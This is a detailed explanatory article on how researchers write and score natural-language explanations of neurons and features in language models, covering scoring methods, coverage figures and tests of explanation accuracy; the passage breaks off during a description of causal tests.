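# Explaining the neurons of language models: how explanations are scored, how many neurons they cover, and what that shows about safety

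## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does it mean to explain one?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Engineers design its architecture, but training sets the values of its weights. A modern model has billions of weights, and nobody decides what any particular one is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by examining the inside of the trained network. One direct method is to describe each neuron in a few words, for example as responding to days of the week or to four-digit years. Part of the motive is safety, since a model's outputs may not show whether it relies on a biased shortcut or deceives its users. Published estimates of the share of neurons that researchers can describe in this way range from under 2 per cent to about 90 per cent across different models and tests.

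The practice of explaining single neurons is older than today's language models. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces it to image networks, where researchers matched single neurons to visual concepts and generated text descriptions for them. In a well-known early case in language, OpenAI researchers found in 2017 that a network trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews had a single unit whose value tracked whether the review was favourable.

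### Where the neurons are

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the token's running state, technically called the residual stream, and it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer applies two parts in turn, attention and a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens. For example, when the model reaches "she" in a long sentence, attention brings information about the woman in the opening clause to that position. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the running state rather than replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

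The neurons are in the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the running state by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list. Attention has no neurons in this sense, so explaining every neuron would still leave a large part of the model unexplained.

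For an ordinary neuron the arithmetic is short:

activation = f(w·x + b)

new running state = old running state + activation × v

Here x is the running state after a rescaling step, w is the neuron's list of input weights, and w·x is their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries). The constant b shifts the total up or down. The output vector v has as many entries as the running state. Training fixes w, b and v, so only the neuron's activation changes from one token to the next. The activation is a single number that sets how much of v the neuron adds.

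In the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, f is a function called GELU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero, and its lowest possible value is about −0.17. An ordinary neuron can therefore add a lot of v or hardly any, but it cannot subtract much. Researchers usually say that such a neuron fires when its activation is above zero, and Feldhus and Kopf follow this convention.

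### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most recent open models use a different kind of neuron, with two sets of input weights where the older kind has one:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is similar to GELU and is defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z). The weights g act as a gate. When g·x is well above zero, the gate is open and SiLU(g·x) is a large positive number. When g·x is well below zero, SiLU(g·x) is close to zero and the neuron has little effect, whatever the value of u·x. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, but the second factor, u·x, can be large in either direction, and it determines the sign of the activation when the gate is open. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that the same gated neuron can therefore add its output vector to the running state in one context and subtract it in another.

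As a toy example, suppose the running state has only three entries and the neuron has g = (1, 1, 0), u = (0, 2, 1) and v = (0, 0, 0.5). The table shows what the neuron does in three contexts, leaving out the rescaling step.

| Running state x | g·x | u·x | Activation | Change to the third entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 5.72 | +2.86 |
| (4, −1, 0) | 3 | −2 | −5.72 | −2.86 |
| (−4, 1, 0) | −3 | 2 | −0.28 | −0.14 |

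In the first two rows the gate is equally open (SiLU(3) is about 2.86), and the neuron's activations are equal in size but opposite in sign. In the third row the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is small. An ordinary GELU neuron with input weights (1, 1, 0) and no bias would have activations of 3.00, 3.00 and −0.004 on the same three states, so it would not distinguish the first two.

This is why some audits count two units for every gated neuron, a positive pole and a negative pole, and look for a separate explanation for each. The two poles may well have related functions. Gerstner and Schütze imagine a neuron whose gate opens when the model predicts a verb next, and whose other input weights respond to "review" as a candidate for the next token. If the output vector also points in the "review" direction, the positive pole makes "review" more likely where it was already likely,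 and the negative pole makes it less likely where it was already unlikely. This could reasonably be counted as one function or two.

The sign of an activation has no meaning in itself, because reversing the signs of u and v together swaps the neuron's positive and negative poles without changing what the neuron does. A pole can also include more than one state of the neuron. A negative activation usually comes from an open gate and a negative u·x, but it can also come from a gate slightly below zero and a positive u·x. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which these small negative gate values matter. Someone who looks only at a pole's strongest examples will mostly see cases where the gate is open.

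### How many neurons a model has

The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers times the width of the middle list in each feed-forward block. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, or 307,200 in total. Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba that uses gated neurons, has 64 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for a model with the Qwen3 architecture, lists 25,600 neurons per layer, five times the 5,120 numbers in the running state. That makes 64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons, and twice as many poles.

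A person working 2,000 hours a year who spent one minute on each of Qwen3-32B's neurons would need almost 14 years to finish. This is why researchers are interested in having language models write the explanations.

### What an explanation can claim

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They released the results as a public dataset. One of the explanations reads, in full, "years, specifically four-digit years". It looks complete, but a reader could take it to mean at least three things.

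At its most modest, an explanation is an input claim, meaning a claim about what makes the neuron fire. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) interpret this strictly to mean that the activation should be above zero on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. They wrote sentences to test an explanation about years. The neuron correctly fired on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba. But it did not fire on "2003" in a phrase about re-entry, and it did fire during a sentence about revamping a website, which contains no year. An input claim can therefore predict activity where there is none or miss activity that is there, and checking for only one of these errors can make the explanation look more accurate than it is.

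An output claim describes how the neuron's firing affects the model's predictions. The explanation "four-digit years" doesn't specify this, because a neuron that fires on years might make a closing bracket, a comma or another year more likely. Researchers can look for the effect using the weights alone. The notes to OpenAI's dataset, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces, define an output weight for each pairing of a neuron and a token, which is roughly the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the token's vector. If the weight is large and positive, the neuron directly raises the odds of that token when it fires. This leaves out any effect the neuron has through later layers, so the fuller check is a causal test, in which researchers change the neuron's value while the model is running and see whether the output shifts as the explanation predicts.

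In practice, what a neuron responds to can differ greatly from what it adds. Gerstner and Schütze compared these two directions across 12 models with gated neurons. Neurons in the early-middle layers of all 12 tended to add more of what they had detected, while those in the late layers tended to remove it. Two neurons could therefore both be correctly labelled "four-digit years" and have opposite effects on the running state.

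A role claim goes further still and describes the part the neuron plays in some computation. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 work, published under the same title as the paper, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could be adding one to a count of sentences. OpenAI acknowledges in the announcement that the method explains only how the neuron responds to the input text, not its downstream effects. Another label from the dataset, quoted by The Decoder, likewise describes only when the neuron fires: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

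Huang and colleagues show how one could test a role claim about a neuron labeled "years". The tester gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which it should complete with 2024. The tester then runs the same prompt again, but sets the neuron to the value it had when the prompt was "The year after 1959 is". If the neuron carries the year through this calculation, the model should now answer 1960. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron's value may reflect the year but make no difference to this task, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. Huang and colleagues describe this as the distinction between a concept that a model encodes and one that it uses. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to act on an explanation, because editing a neuron that only encodes years will not change how the model reasons about them.

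Few interesting computations run through only one neuron, so a full claim about a neuron's role has to mention other units. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing circuits directly through feed-forward neurons. Much other work first replaces the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are units that a second network has learned. The same three readings apply to explanations of these features.

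### One meaning, several meanings, and coverage

A neuron is monosemantic if it has one meaning, and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard account of why polysemantic neurons exist is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Both words depend on a human judgement about what counts as one concept. Feldhus and Kopf's examples of concepts range from words beginning with "anti-" to legal terminology, and one annotator could count as a single concept what another would count as four or five. The judgement also depends on what the annotator notices. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that some neurons might represent single concepts that people do not understand or have no word for. Such a neuron would look polysemantic to everyone who examined it. Nick Cammarata, a co-author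 of the 2023 paper who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since argued that this kind of mistake is common. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes him as calling polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron".

Coverage is the share of units in a given set that have an explanation that passes a given test. A coverage figure is ambiguous unless it is reported with the unit counted (neurons, poles or something else), the test used and, if the test gives a score, the threshold for passing.

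Estimates of how many of GPT-2 XL's neurons can be explained vary widely. The 2023 project scored each explanation by the correlation between the activations that GPT-4 predicted from it and the real ones. By Huang and colleagues' count, about 1,700 neurons, roughly 0.6 per cent of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. A Hindustan Times article, *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, puts the share that Cammarata could interpret in 2023 at 1.7 per cent, which presumably rests on a lower threshold or a different test. The same article reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of these neurons have just one main meaning. The sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about four percentage points. But having one main meaning is a different test from having an explanation that predicts activations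 with a correlation of 0.8, and a neuron could easily pass the first and fail the second.

The percentages also depend on whether poles or whole neurons are counted. Cammarata's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, as quoted by thezvi, are for poles. Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and some 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. If the audit counted both poles of every neuron, the share of whole neurons with one main job at each pole could be as high as 90 per cent, if the remaining poles came in pairs on the same neurons, or as low as 80 per cent, if each belonged to a different neuron.

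## How are explanations of neurons written and scored?

About 0.6 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons reached a score of 0.8 under a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, and much later work adopts or modifies that procedure. It uses language models in three roles. The subject model is the one under study, in this case GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes a short description of one of the subject model's neurons. The simulator uses that description to predict how strongly the neuron will fire on each token of some new text. A description scores higher when the predictions follow the real activations more closely. In the 2023 project, GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator.

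### Writing the explanation

Researchers first run a large sample of text through the subject model, record every neuron's activation on every token, and select the excerpts that activate each neuron most strongly. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 the top five for each neuron. David Atkinson and Sheridan Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, give the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. By either account, the explainer receives less than 0.1 per cent of the text for each neuron.

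The explainer is shown the excerpts that activate a neuron most because neurons tend to fire rarely, and a handful of random excerpts might show almost no activity. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI team found that highly activating examples led to better explanations than random ones. But the explainer gets no information about the neuron's weaker activity, which may have a different cause.

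The prompt lists each excerpt's tokens one per line, each with its activation. For a neuron that fires on years, part of the list might be "opened 0, in 0, 1926 10". Before these excerpts, the prompt gives a few examples, each pairing another neuron's activations with a suitable explanation. GPT-4 then writes an explanation for the new neuron.

This format makes prompts long and hard to follow. Lee and colleagues measured an average of 2,338 tokens per prompt and tried four shorter formats. The most successful one gives the excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of the most active tokens, and uses 959 tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average simulation score of randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average rose from 0.121 to 0.124, which is well within the margin of error, so the format seems to matter mainly for weaker explainers.

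Five of the paper's authors also rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4's explanations averaged above 4 with every prompt format. The rated neurons came from the better-explained part of GPT-2 XL, but the average simulation score for neurons of this kind was only about 0.23. An explanation can evidently look good to someone who reads it beside the neuron's displayed activations and still predict activations poorly.

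OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, then having it revise the explanation based on how the neuron activated on them. For example, if the first draft says "four-digit years", GPT-4 might propose a sentence containing a four-digit price. If the neuron fires on the price, the explanation has to be broader. Larger explainers also scored higher on average, although GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people.

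Nobody has the correct explanation of a real neuron to compare with, so the OpenAI team also made "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns designed around a known answer. These test the explainer separately from the simulator, but there are few of them. Lee and colleagues used 19, and their comparison of prompts on the puzzles had borderline statistical significance.

### Predicting activations from the explanation

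The simulator's prompt contains the explanation and a new excerpt, again with one token per line. Each line has the word "unknown" where the activation would go. According to the instructions, activations run from 0 to 10 and most will be 0.

A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input, even where the next token is already there. Researchers can therefore check which numbers the simulator gave high probability in place of each "unknown". One pass over the prompt gives predictions for the whole excerpt, without the simulator writing them out.

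At each position, the OpenAI method takes the 15 most probable tokens, keeps only the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The predicted activation is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose that the explanation is "four-digit years" and the token is "1926". The simulator gives a probability of 0.4 to the number 9, 0.3 to 8, 0.1 to 10 and 0.1 to 0, and the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that aren't numbers. The prediction is then

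(0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9 = 7.8

Averaging preserves some of the simulator's uncertainty. If the simulator assigns equal probability to 0 and 10, the prediction is 5, even if 5 itself had almost no probability.

These predictions are on an arbitrary scale, while a neuron's real activations might peak at 5 or at 50. Calibration converts the predictions into the neuron's own units. In a simple case, it might halve every prediction, so a predicted 8 becomes 4. Whether this affects the score depends on which scoring method the researchers use.

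The one-pass method requires the probabilities that a model gives to tokens in its own prompt, and the companies that sell the strongest closed models generally don't provide them. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as a simulator for a similar reason, so they used a version of GPT-3.5. The alternative to the one-pass method is to send a separate request for every token, which costs much more.

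### The simulation score

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. If a stands for the real activations, p for the predictions, and ā and p̄ for their averages, the formula is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens in the scoring text. The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if they move in opposite directions.

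An imaginary neuron fires on years and, a little less strongly, on days of the week, but its explanation mentions only years. The table shows a six-token excerpt, in which the average activation is 2.5 and the average prediction is 1.83.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction | Real minus average | Prediction minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.83 | 4.58 |
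| in | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.83 | 4.58 |
| 1926 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.17 | 39.42 |
| , | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.83 | 2.75 |
| closed | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1.83 | 4.58 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

The products add up to 56.5. The squared differences add up to 63.5 for the real activations and 64.8 for the predictions, so the score is 56.5 / √(63.5 × 64.8), or 0.88. That would put the neuron among the best explained in GPT-2 XL, although the explanation largely misses one of its two peaks.

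Most of the score comes from "1926", which supplies 39.4 of the 56.5. The four tokens with low activity supply another 16.5, because predicting low activity correctly also raises the score. "Tuesday" adds almost nothing. If the simulator had predicted 0 for it, the score would still have been 0.76, and a perfect prediction of 6 would have raised it only to 0.99.

Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number or adding a constant to them does not change a correlation, so calibration has no effect on it. Calibration does affect measures that penalize predictions for being too large or too small. One of these is R², which the code that OpenAI released with its explanations also computes. It compares the squared errors of the predictions with the variation in the real activations. In the example, R² is 0.72 for the raw predictions. Calibrating them with the best-fitting straight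 line raises it to 0.78, the square of the correlation of 0.88. This means that the explanation accounts for a little over three-quarters of the variation in the neuron's activity.

Researchers normally compute one correlation over all the tokens from several excerpts, rather than averaging a separate score for each excerpt. A separate score would be undefined for any excerpt on which the neuron's activation is zero throughout, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

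OpenAI takes a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. The score depends on both the explanation and the simulator, so a good explanation will score poorly if the simulator misinterprets it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B. This makes it hard to compare scores from studies that use different simulators, even if they use the same formula.

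The opposite worry is that an explanation might help another language model predict the neuron in a way that makes no sense to people, which Atkinson and Feucht call steganography. The OpenAI team tested for this by asking people to judge explanations, and they preferred the ones with higher scores. This makes steganography unlikely to be the general reason for high scores, but it is weaker evidence about any single neuron.

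### Which text the score uses

The same explanation can score very differently on different text. Scoring on random text alone comes closest to measuring how well the explanation predicts the neuron in ordinary use. But neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may include few or no cases where the neuron is active, which makes the score noisy. The OpenAI team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mixture of highly activating excerpts and random ones.

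Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixture. If a neuron responds to several things, there may be no short explanation that predicts all of its behaviour. Including top excerpts at least lets researchers check that the method can find and test an explanation of the strongest activity.

The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on years, 2 on words for money, and zero otherwise. The explanation is "four-digit years", and the simulator applies it perfectly. A top-and-random sample of 640 tokens might contain ten years and ten money words, which gives a correlation of 0.97. A purely random sample of the same size might contain one year and 20 money words, which gives a correlation of only 0.67 for the same neuron, explanation and simulator.

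The top-and-random score mostly measures whether the explanation fits the neuron when it fires strongly, while the random score gives more weight to the neuron's everyday activity. It is unclear in each case whether the everyday activity matters, since each weak activation changes the output less but weak activations may be far more common. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests 18 measures for explanations and finds that top-and-random sampling is among the methods that fail its basic checks, although Pearson correlation itself passes.

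Explanations of most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, even when the scoring included top excerpts. Atkinson and Feucht cite an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10.

### Ablation scores

A correlation treats all tokens alike, whether or not the neuron's activity there has any influence on what the model predicts next. The ablation score, which the OpenAI team also developed, takes this influence into account. They replace the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the subject model is running, and measure how much its output changes. For comparison they run the model again with the neuron fixed at its average activation, so that it carries no information about the text. The score is

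1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with average activation)

They measure the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, averaged over token positions and texts. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the average divergence is 0.001 with the predicted activations and 0.004 with the fixed activation, the ablation score is 1 − 0.001/0.004 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the model's output is the same with the simulated neuron as with the real one. A score of 0 means the explanation is no better than knowing nothing about when the neuron fires, and a misleading explanation can score below 0.

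For this score, the predictions must be calibrated to the neuron's own units before they can replace its activations. Unlike a correlation, the score also depends on how much each error affects the model's next prediction. In the earlier example, missing "Tuesday" would lower the score a lot if the model relied on that activation, but only a little if the activation hardly affected the next prediction.

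However, an ablation score still tests a claim about the neuron's input. The simulator uses the explanation only to predict when the neuron fires, and the neuron's own output vector then produces the effect. An explanation could therefore score well without describing what the neuron does to the output, and adding a correct description of that would not raise its score. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the OpenAI team considered ablation scoring the better measure but found that it took a lot of computation, and mostly used correlation after finding that it was a reasonable proxy.

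### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group EleutherAI, wanted to score explanations for millions of sparse autoencoder features rather than neurons. A feature is exactly zero on almost all text, so predicting its activation mostly means predicting whether it is active at all. They therefore treated each explanation as a classifier, which should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

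In detection scoring, a language model receives the explanation and a set of short passages, and has to pick out those that activate the feature. It doesn't have to predict where in a passage the feature activates or how strongly. If the explanation is "four-digit years", the model should select a passage that mentions 1926 and reject one without a four-digit year. In their comparisons of explanation methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature. They drew the activating passages equally from ten bands of activation strength, which gives a much broader sample than the top excerpts.

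Fuzzing works at the level of single tokens. The researchers mark certain tokens in each passage, and the scorer has to identify the passages in which the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. With the same explanation, marking "1926" in "opened in 1926" would be correct, and marking "opened" would be incorrect.

A feature with a high fuzzing score and a low detection score may have an explanation that identifies the right word but misses the context. For example, a feature might be active on the word "the" only in sports reports, while its explanation mentions only the word. In fuzzing, the scorer will usually recognize the correct markers, because they are on "the". In detection, it will have trouble picking out the sports reports, because nearly every passage contains "the".

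An explanation with the same fault can still get a high simulation score. EleutherAI argues in a blog post that simulation scoring favours recall, meaning that it rewards an explanation for covering cases where the unit is active more than it penalizes the explanation for covering cases where the unit is inactive. If a feature is active only on certain uses of "stop", a simulator that marks every "stop" could still correlate highly with the feature's actual activations.

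The table shows the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, using 100 passages for each, and how well each score agreed with human ratings.

| Score | What the scoring model has to do | Cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 in one pass, $18,700 token by token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
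| Fuzzing | Pick out the passages with the right tokens marked | $676 | 0.69 |

The human ratings cover only 81 explanations, so fuzzing's lead over simulation could easily be due to chance. But these figures show no sign that the tests that need less compute are worse. Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with each other on 800 explanations. Fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation, which makes sense because both depend mainly on finding the active tokens. Detection agreed with simulation considerably less.

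They tried two further tests. One measures whether a language model predicts activating text better when given the explanation, and the other uses a small model to measure how similar the explanation is to each passage. The second costs only about $50 per 100,000 features. Scores from both tests correlated with human ratings at little more than 0.3, so the tests are more useful for throwing out bad explanations than for judging good ones.

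At the prices in the table, fuzzing scores for all of Qwen3-32B's 1.6 million neurons would cost about $11,000. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at $219,100 per 100,000 units, would cost about $3.6 million. Scoring both poles of each neuron separately would double these costs.

To apply detection and fuzzing to ordinary neurons, researchers have to choose a cutoff above which they call a neuron active, because the activation of a neuron with a GELU or SiLU function is almost never exactly zero. This difficulty hardly exists for autoencoder features. A high cutoff tends to favour explanations of the strongest examples, while a low one includes weak activity that may have no clear pattern.

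The new scores also changed what counts as a good way to write explanations. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations based only on top examples with explanations based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Those from top examples were more concise and specific, and better at rejecting text on which the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Explanations from the whole range were more accurate on average but risked being too broad to mean much. Scoring both kinds only on top examples would not have revealed this trade-off.

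### Intervention scores and descriptions of the output

All the scores so far test explanations of when a unit is active. In intervention scoring, researchers explain what the unit does to the model's text, then change the unit's value and check whether that effect appears.

Paulo and colleagues do this in three steps. They let the subject model continue a prompt as usual, and let it continue the same prompt again with the feature's value changed. A second language model, the scorer, then reads each continuation and gives a probability for the explanation. The score is the average rise in the logarithm of this probability:

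S = average of [ log P(explanation given changed text) − log P(explanation given normal text) ]

Suppose the explanation is "words about reputation". If the scorer gives it a probability of 0.001 given the normal text and 0.02 given the changed text, the pair contributes log 20, or about 3.0. If the change makes no difference to the text, the contribution averages zero.

A strong enough intervention can make almost any unit look interpretable, because the model may start repeating a few words, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between interventions of equal strength, which they define by how much each one changes the model's next-token probabilities.

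The reputation example is a real feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Activating it makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, when guessing would give about 0.5. The feature tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and the text at those points can vary widely. Someone using only detection or fuzzing would probably have classified the feature as unexplained.

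Paulo and colleagues found many features like this in layer 32 of the same model. Fuzzing scores and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation, so features whose inputs were harder to describe tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. As a check, they scored features from a randomly initialized autoencoder and real features with randomly assigned explanations. The scores for real features with their own explanations were clearly different from both. These results support the view that some units scored low in earlier surveys because they were given the wrong kind of explanation, rather than because they had no clear function. However, the results come from features in one layer, not from neurons.

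Describing a unit's effects has another advantage as models become more capable. To describe the unit's inputs, an explainer has to work out what the earlier layers computed, which may be difficult if the model is doing something complicated. But the unit's effect may still be simple, such as making a certain group of words more likely.

Another way to account for a unit's output in an explanation, which takes less compute, is to list the tokens with the largest output weights, which the unit directly makes more likely. Neuronpedia, a public website for explanations of model components, has given the explainer such a list along with the usual activating text since May 2025, in a version of the OpenAI prompt called *np_token-act-pair-logits*.

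This method takes little compute because it doesn't require running the model with altered activations, but like any reading of the output weights, it leaves out effects through later layers. An explanation that covers both inputs and outputs is also harder to score. Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only the part about inputs, so adding a correct remark about outputs could leave the score unchanged or even lower it.

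### Explainers trained on their own model

The explainers described so far are general-purpose language models that work from examples. A model can also be trained for the task. The research lab Transluce did this for neurons in 2024. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself.

Their explainer receives the unit itself as a vector, rather than text that activates it. The researchers insert this vector into the explainer's input where a word's vector would normally go, and ask what kind of text activates the unit. They train the explainer to answer with an existing description of that unit. If the explainer is a different model with vectors of a different length, they also train a conversion step between the two.

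Li and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The units were again autoencoder features, this time in the running state after each layer, and their descriptions came from Neuronpedia. Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of the training data. A language model judged how closely each explanation matched the existing description, and a simulator produced a correlation score in the usual way. They also tested the explainers on complete running states from ordinary text, which are quite unlike the single features in the training data.

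| Explainer | Match with existing description | Simulation score, new features | Simulation score, complete states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70% | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74% | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 59% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 40% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
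| Existing descriptions | 100% | 0.43 | – |

Training helped a great deal, and the trained model did much better than copying the description of the most similar feature it had seen. Its simulation score was even slightly higher than that of the existing descriptions, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in those descriptions. A trained explainer can average out random errors because they don't repeat from one feature to the next, but it would presumably learn systematic ones, such as routinely leaving out weak activations.

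The evidence for a special advantage in explaining oneself is more mixed. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3-8B and, on complete states, also beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, did just as well as Llama 3.1 8B. Having similar internal vectors seems to help, and a model is naturally most similar to itself. The 70B model's results also suggest this. The table shows its scores after the researchers had first trained its conversion step to line up the two models' vectors. Without this training, it scored only 0.13 on complete states.

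Self-explanation needs little training data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8 per cent of the training set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure. Qwen3-8B, whose final performance was lower, reached 24 to 66 per cent of it. Researchers could therefore use an expensive method to describe a small share of a model's units carefully, then train the model to describe the rest.

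It is less clear that this would work for neurons. In early experiments, Li and colleagues found that the explainers had difficulty reproducing descriptions of units from parts of the model other than the running state. They suspect that the vector has to come from the same kind of place in the model as where they insert it.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of causal experiments. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B a sentence to complete, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced part of its internal state with the state from a sentence about Rome. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5 per cent for Qwen3-8B without training. Each experiment altered the state across a whole block of layers, so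 the predictions do not concern single neurons, but they show that researchers can train an explainer on causal results as well as on descriptions of inputs. Li and colleagues still advise checking such self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

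## Does a high score show that an explanation is right?

About 1,700 of GPT-2 XL's neurons have an explanation with a simulation score of at least 0.8. If a high score shows that an explanation is right, few of these explanations should be wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this in two ways. They checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that its explanation describes and on nothing else, and they checked whether neurons with a given label affect the model's answers.

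### Testing the highest-scoring explanations on new sentences

For the first test, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the 1,700 neurons. To get text that fits an explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and write a sentence using each one. To get text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation, they searched a large corpus for places where the neuron fires and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covers them. In a manual check, over 95 per cent of the test sentences were valid, and the researchers left out the faulty and ambiguous ones.

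On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that fit their explanations (the precision), and 50 per cent of the text they fired on fit the explanations (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero, so the real explanations contain information. But even among the best-scoring 0.6 per cent of neurons, about a third of the predicted firing didn't happen, and the explanations didn't account for half of the actual firing.

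Some of the errors suggest what a better explanation might have been. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and it tended to miss days that didn't follow "on". Another neuron's explanation was that it responded to small or minor changes, but it fired about as strongly on "major" and "enormous". The researchers examined 100 explanations that missed some of a neuron's activity, and at least six of the failures involved antonyms like these. In most cases, the uncovered text was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of its own.

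The test is demanding because it counts any activation above zero as firing, while the explainer was given only each neuron's strongest examples. Some of the missing recall is therefore probably weak activity that those examples didn't include. Vague wording also makes errors hard to count. More than 30 per cent of the explanations in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to", and a reader can't tell whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pizza toppings, other Italian food or both.

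The simulation score missed so many errors of precision because OpenAI scored each neuron on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. Its mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. The explanation will almost always get a perfect score, even though it names a year that the neuron ignores.

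### Changing the neurons' values

The second test is causal. Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that together cover 80,000 of the explanations, and designed two tasks for each concept. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is". The researchers then replace the values of some neurons with their values from the same prompt about another country, and check whether the model now outputs that country's capital. They ran 256 pairs of prompts per task, using only prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

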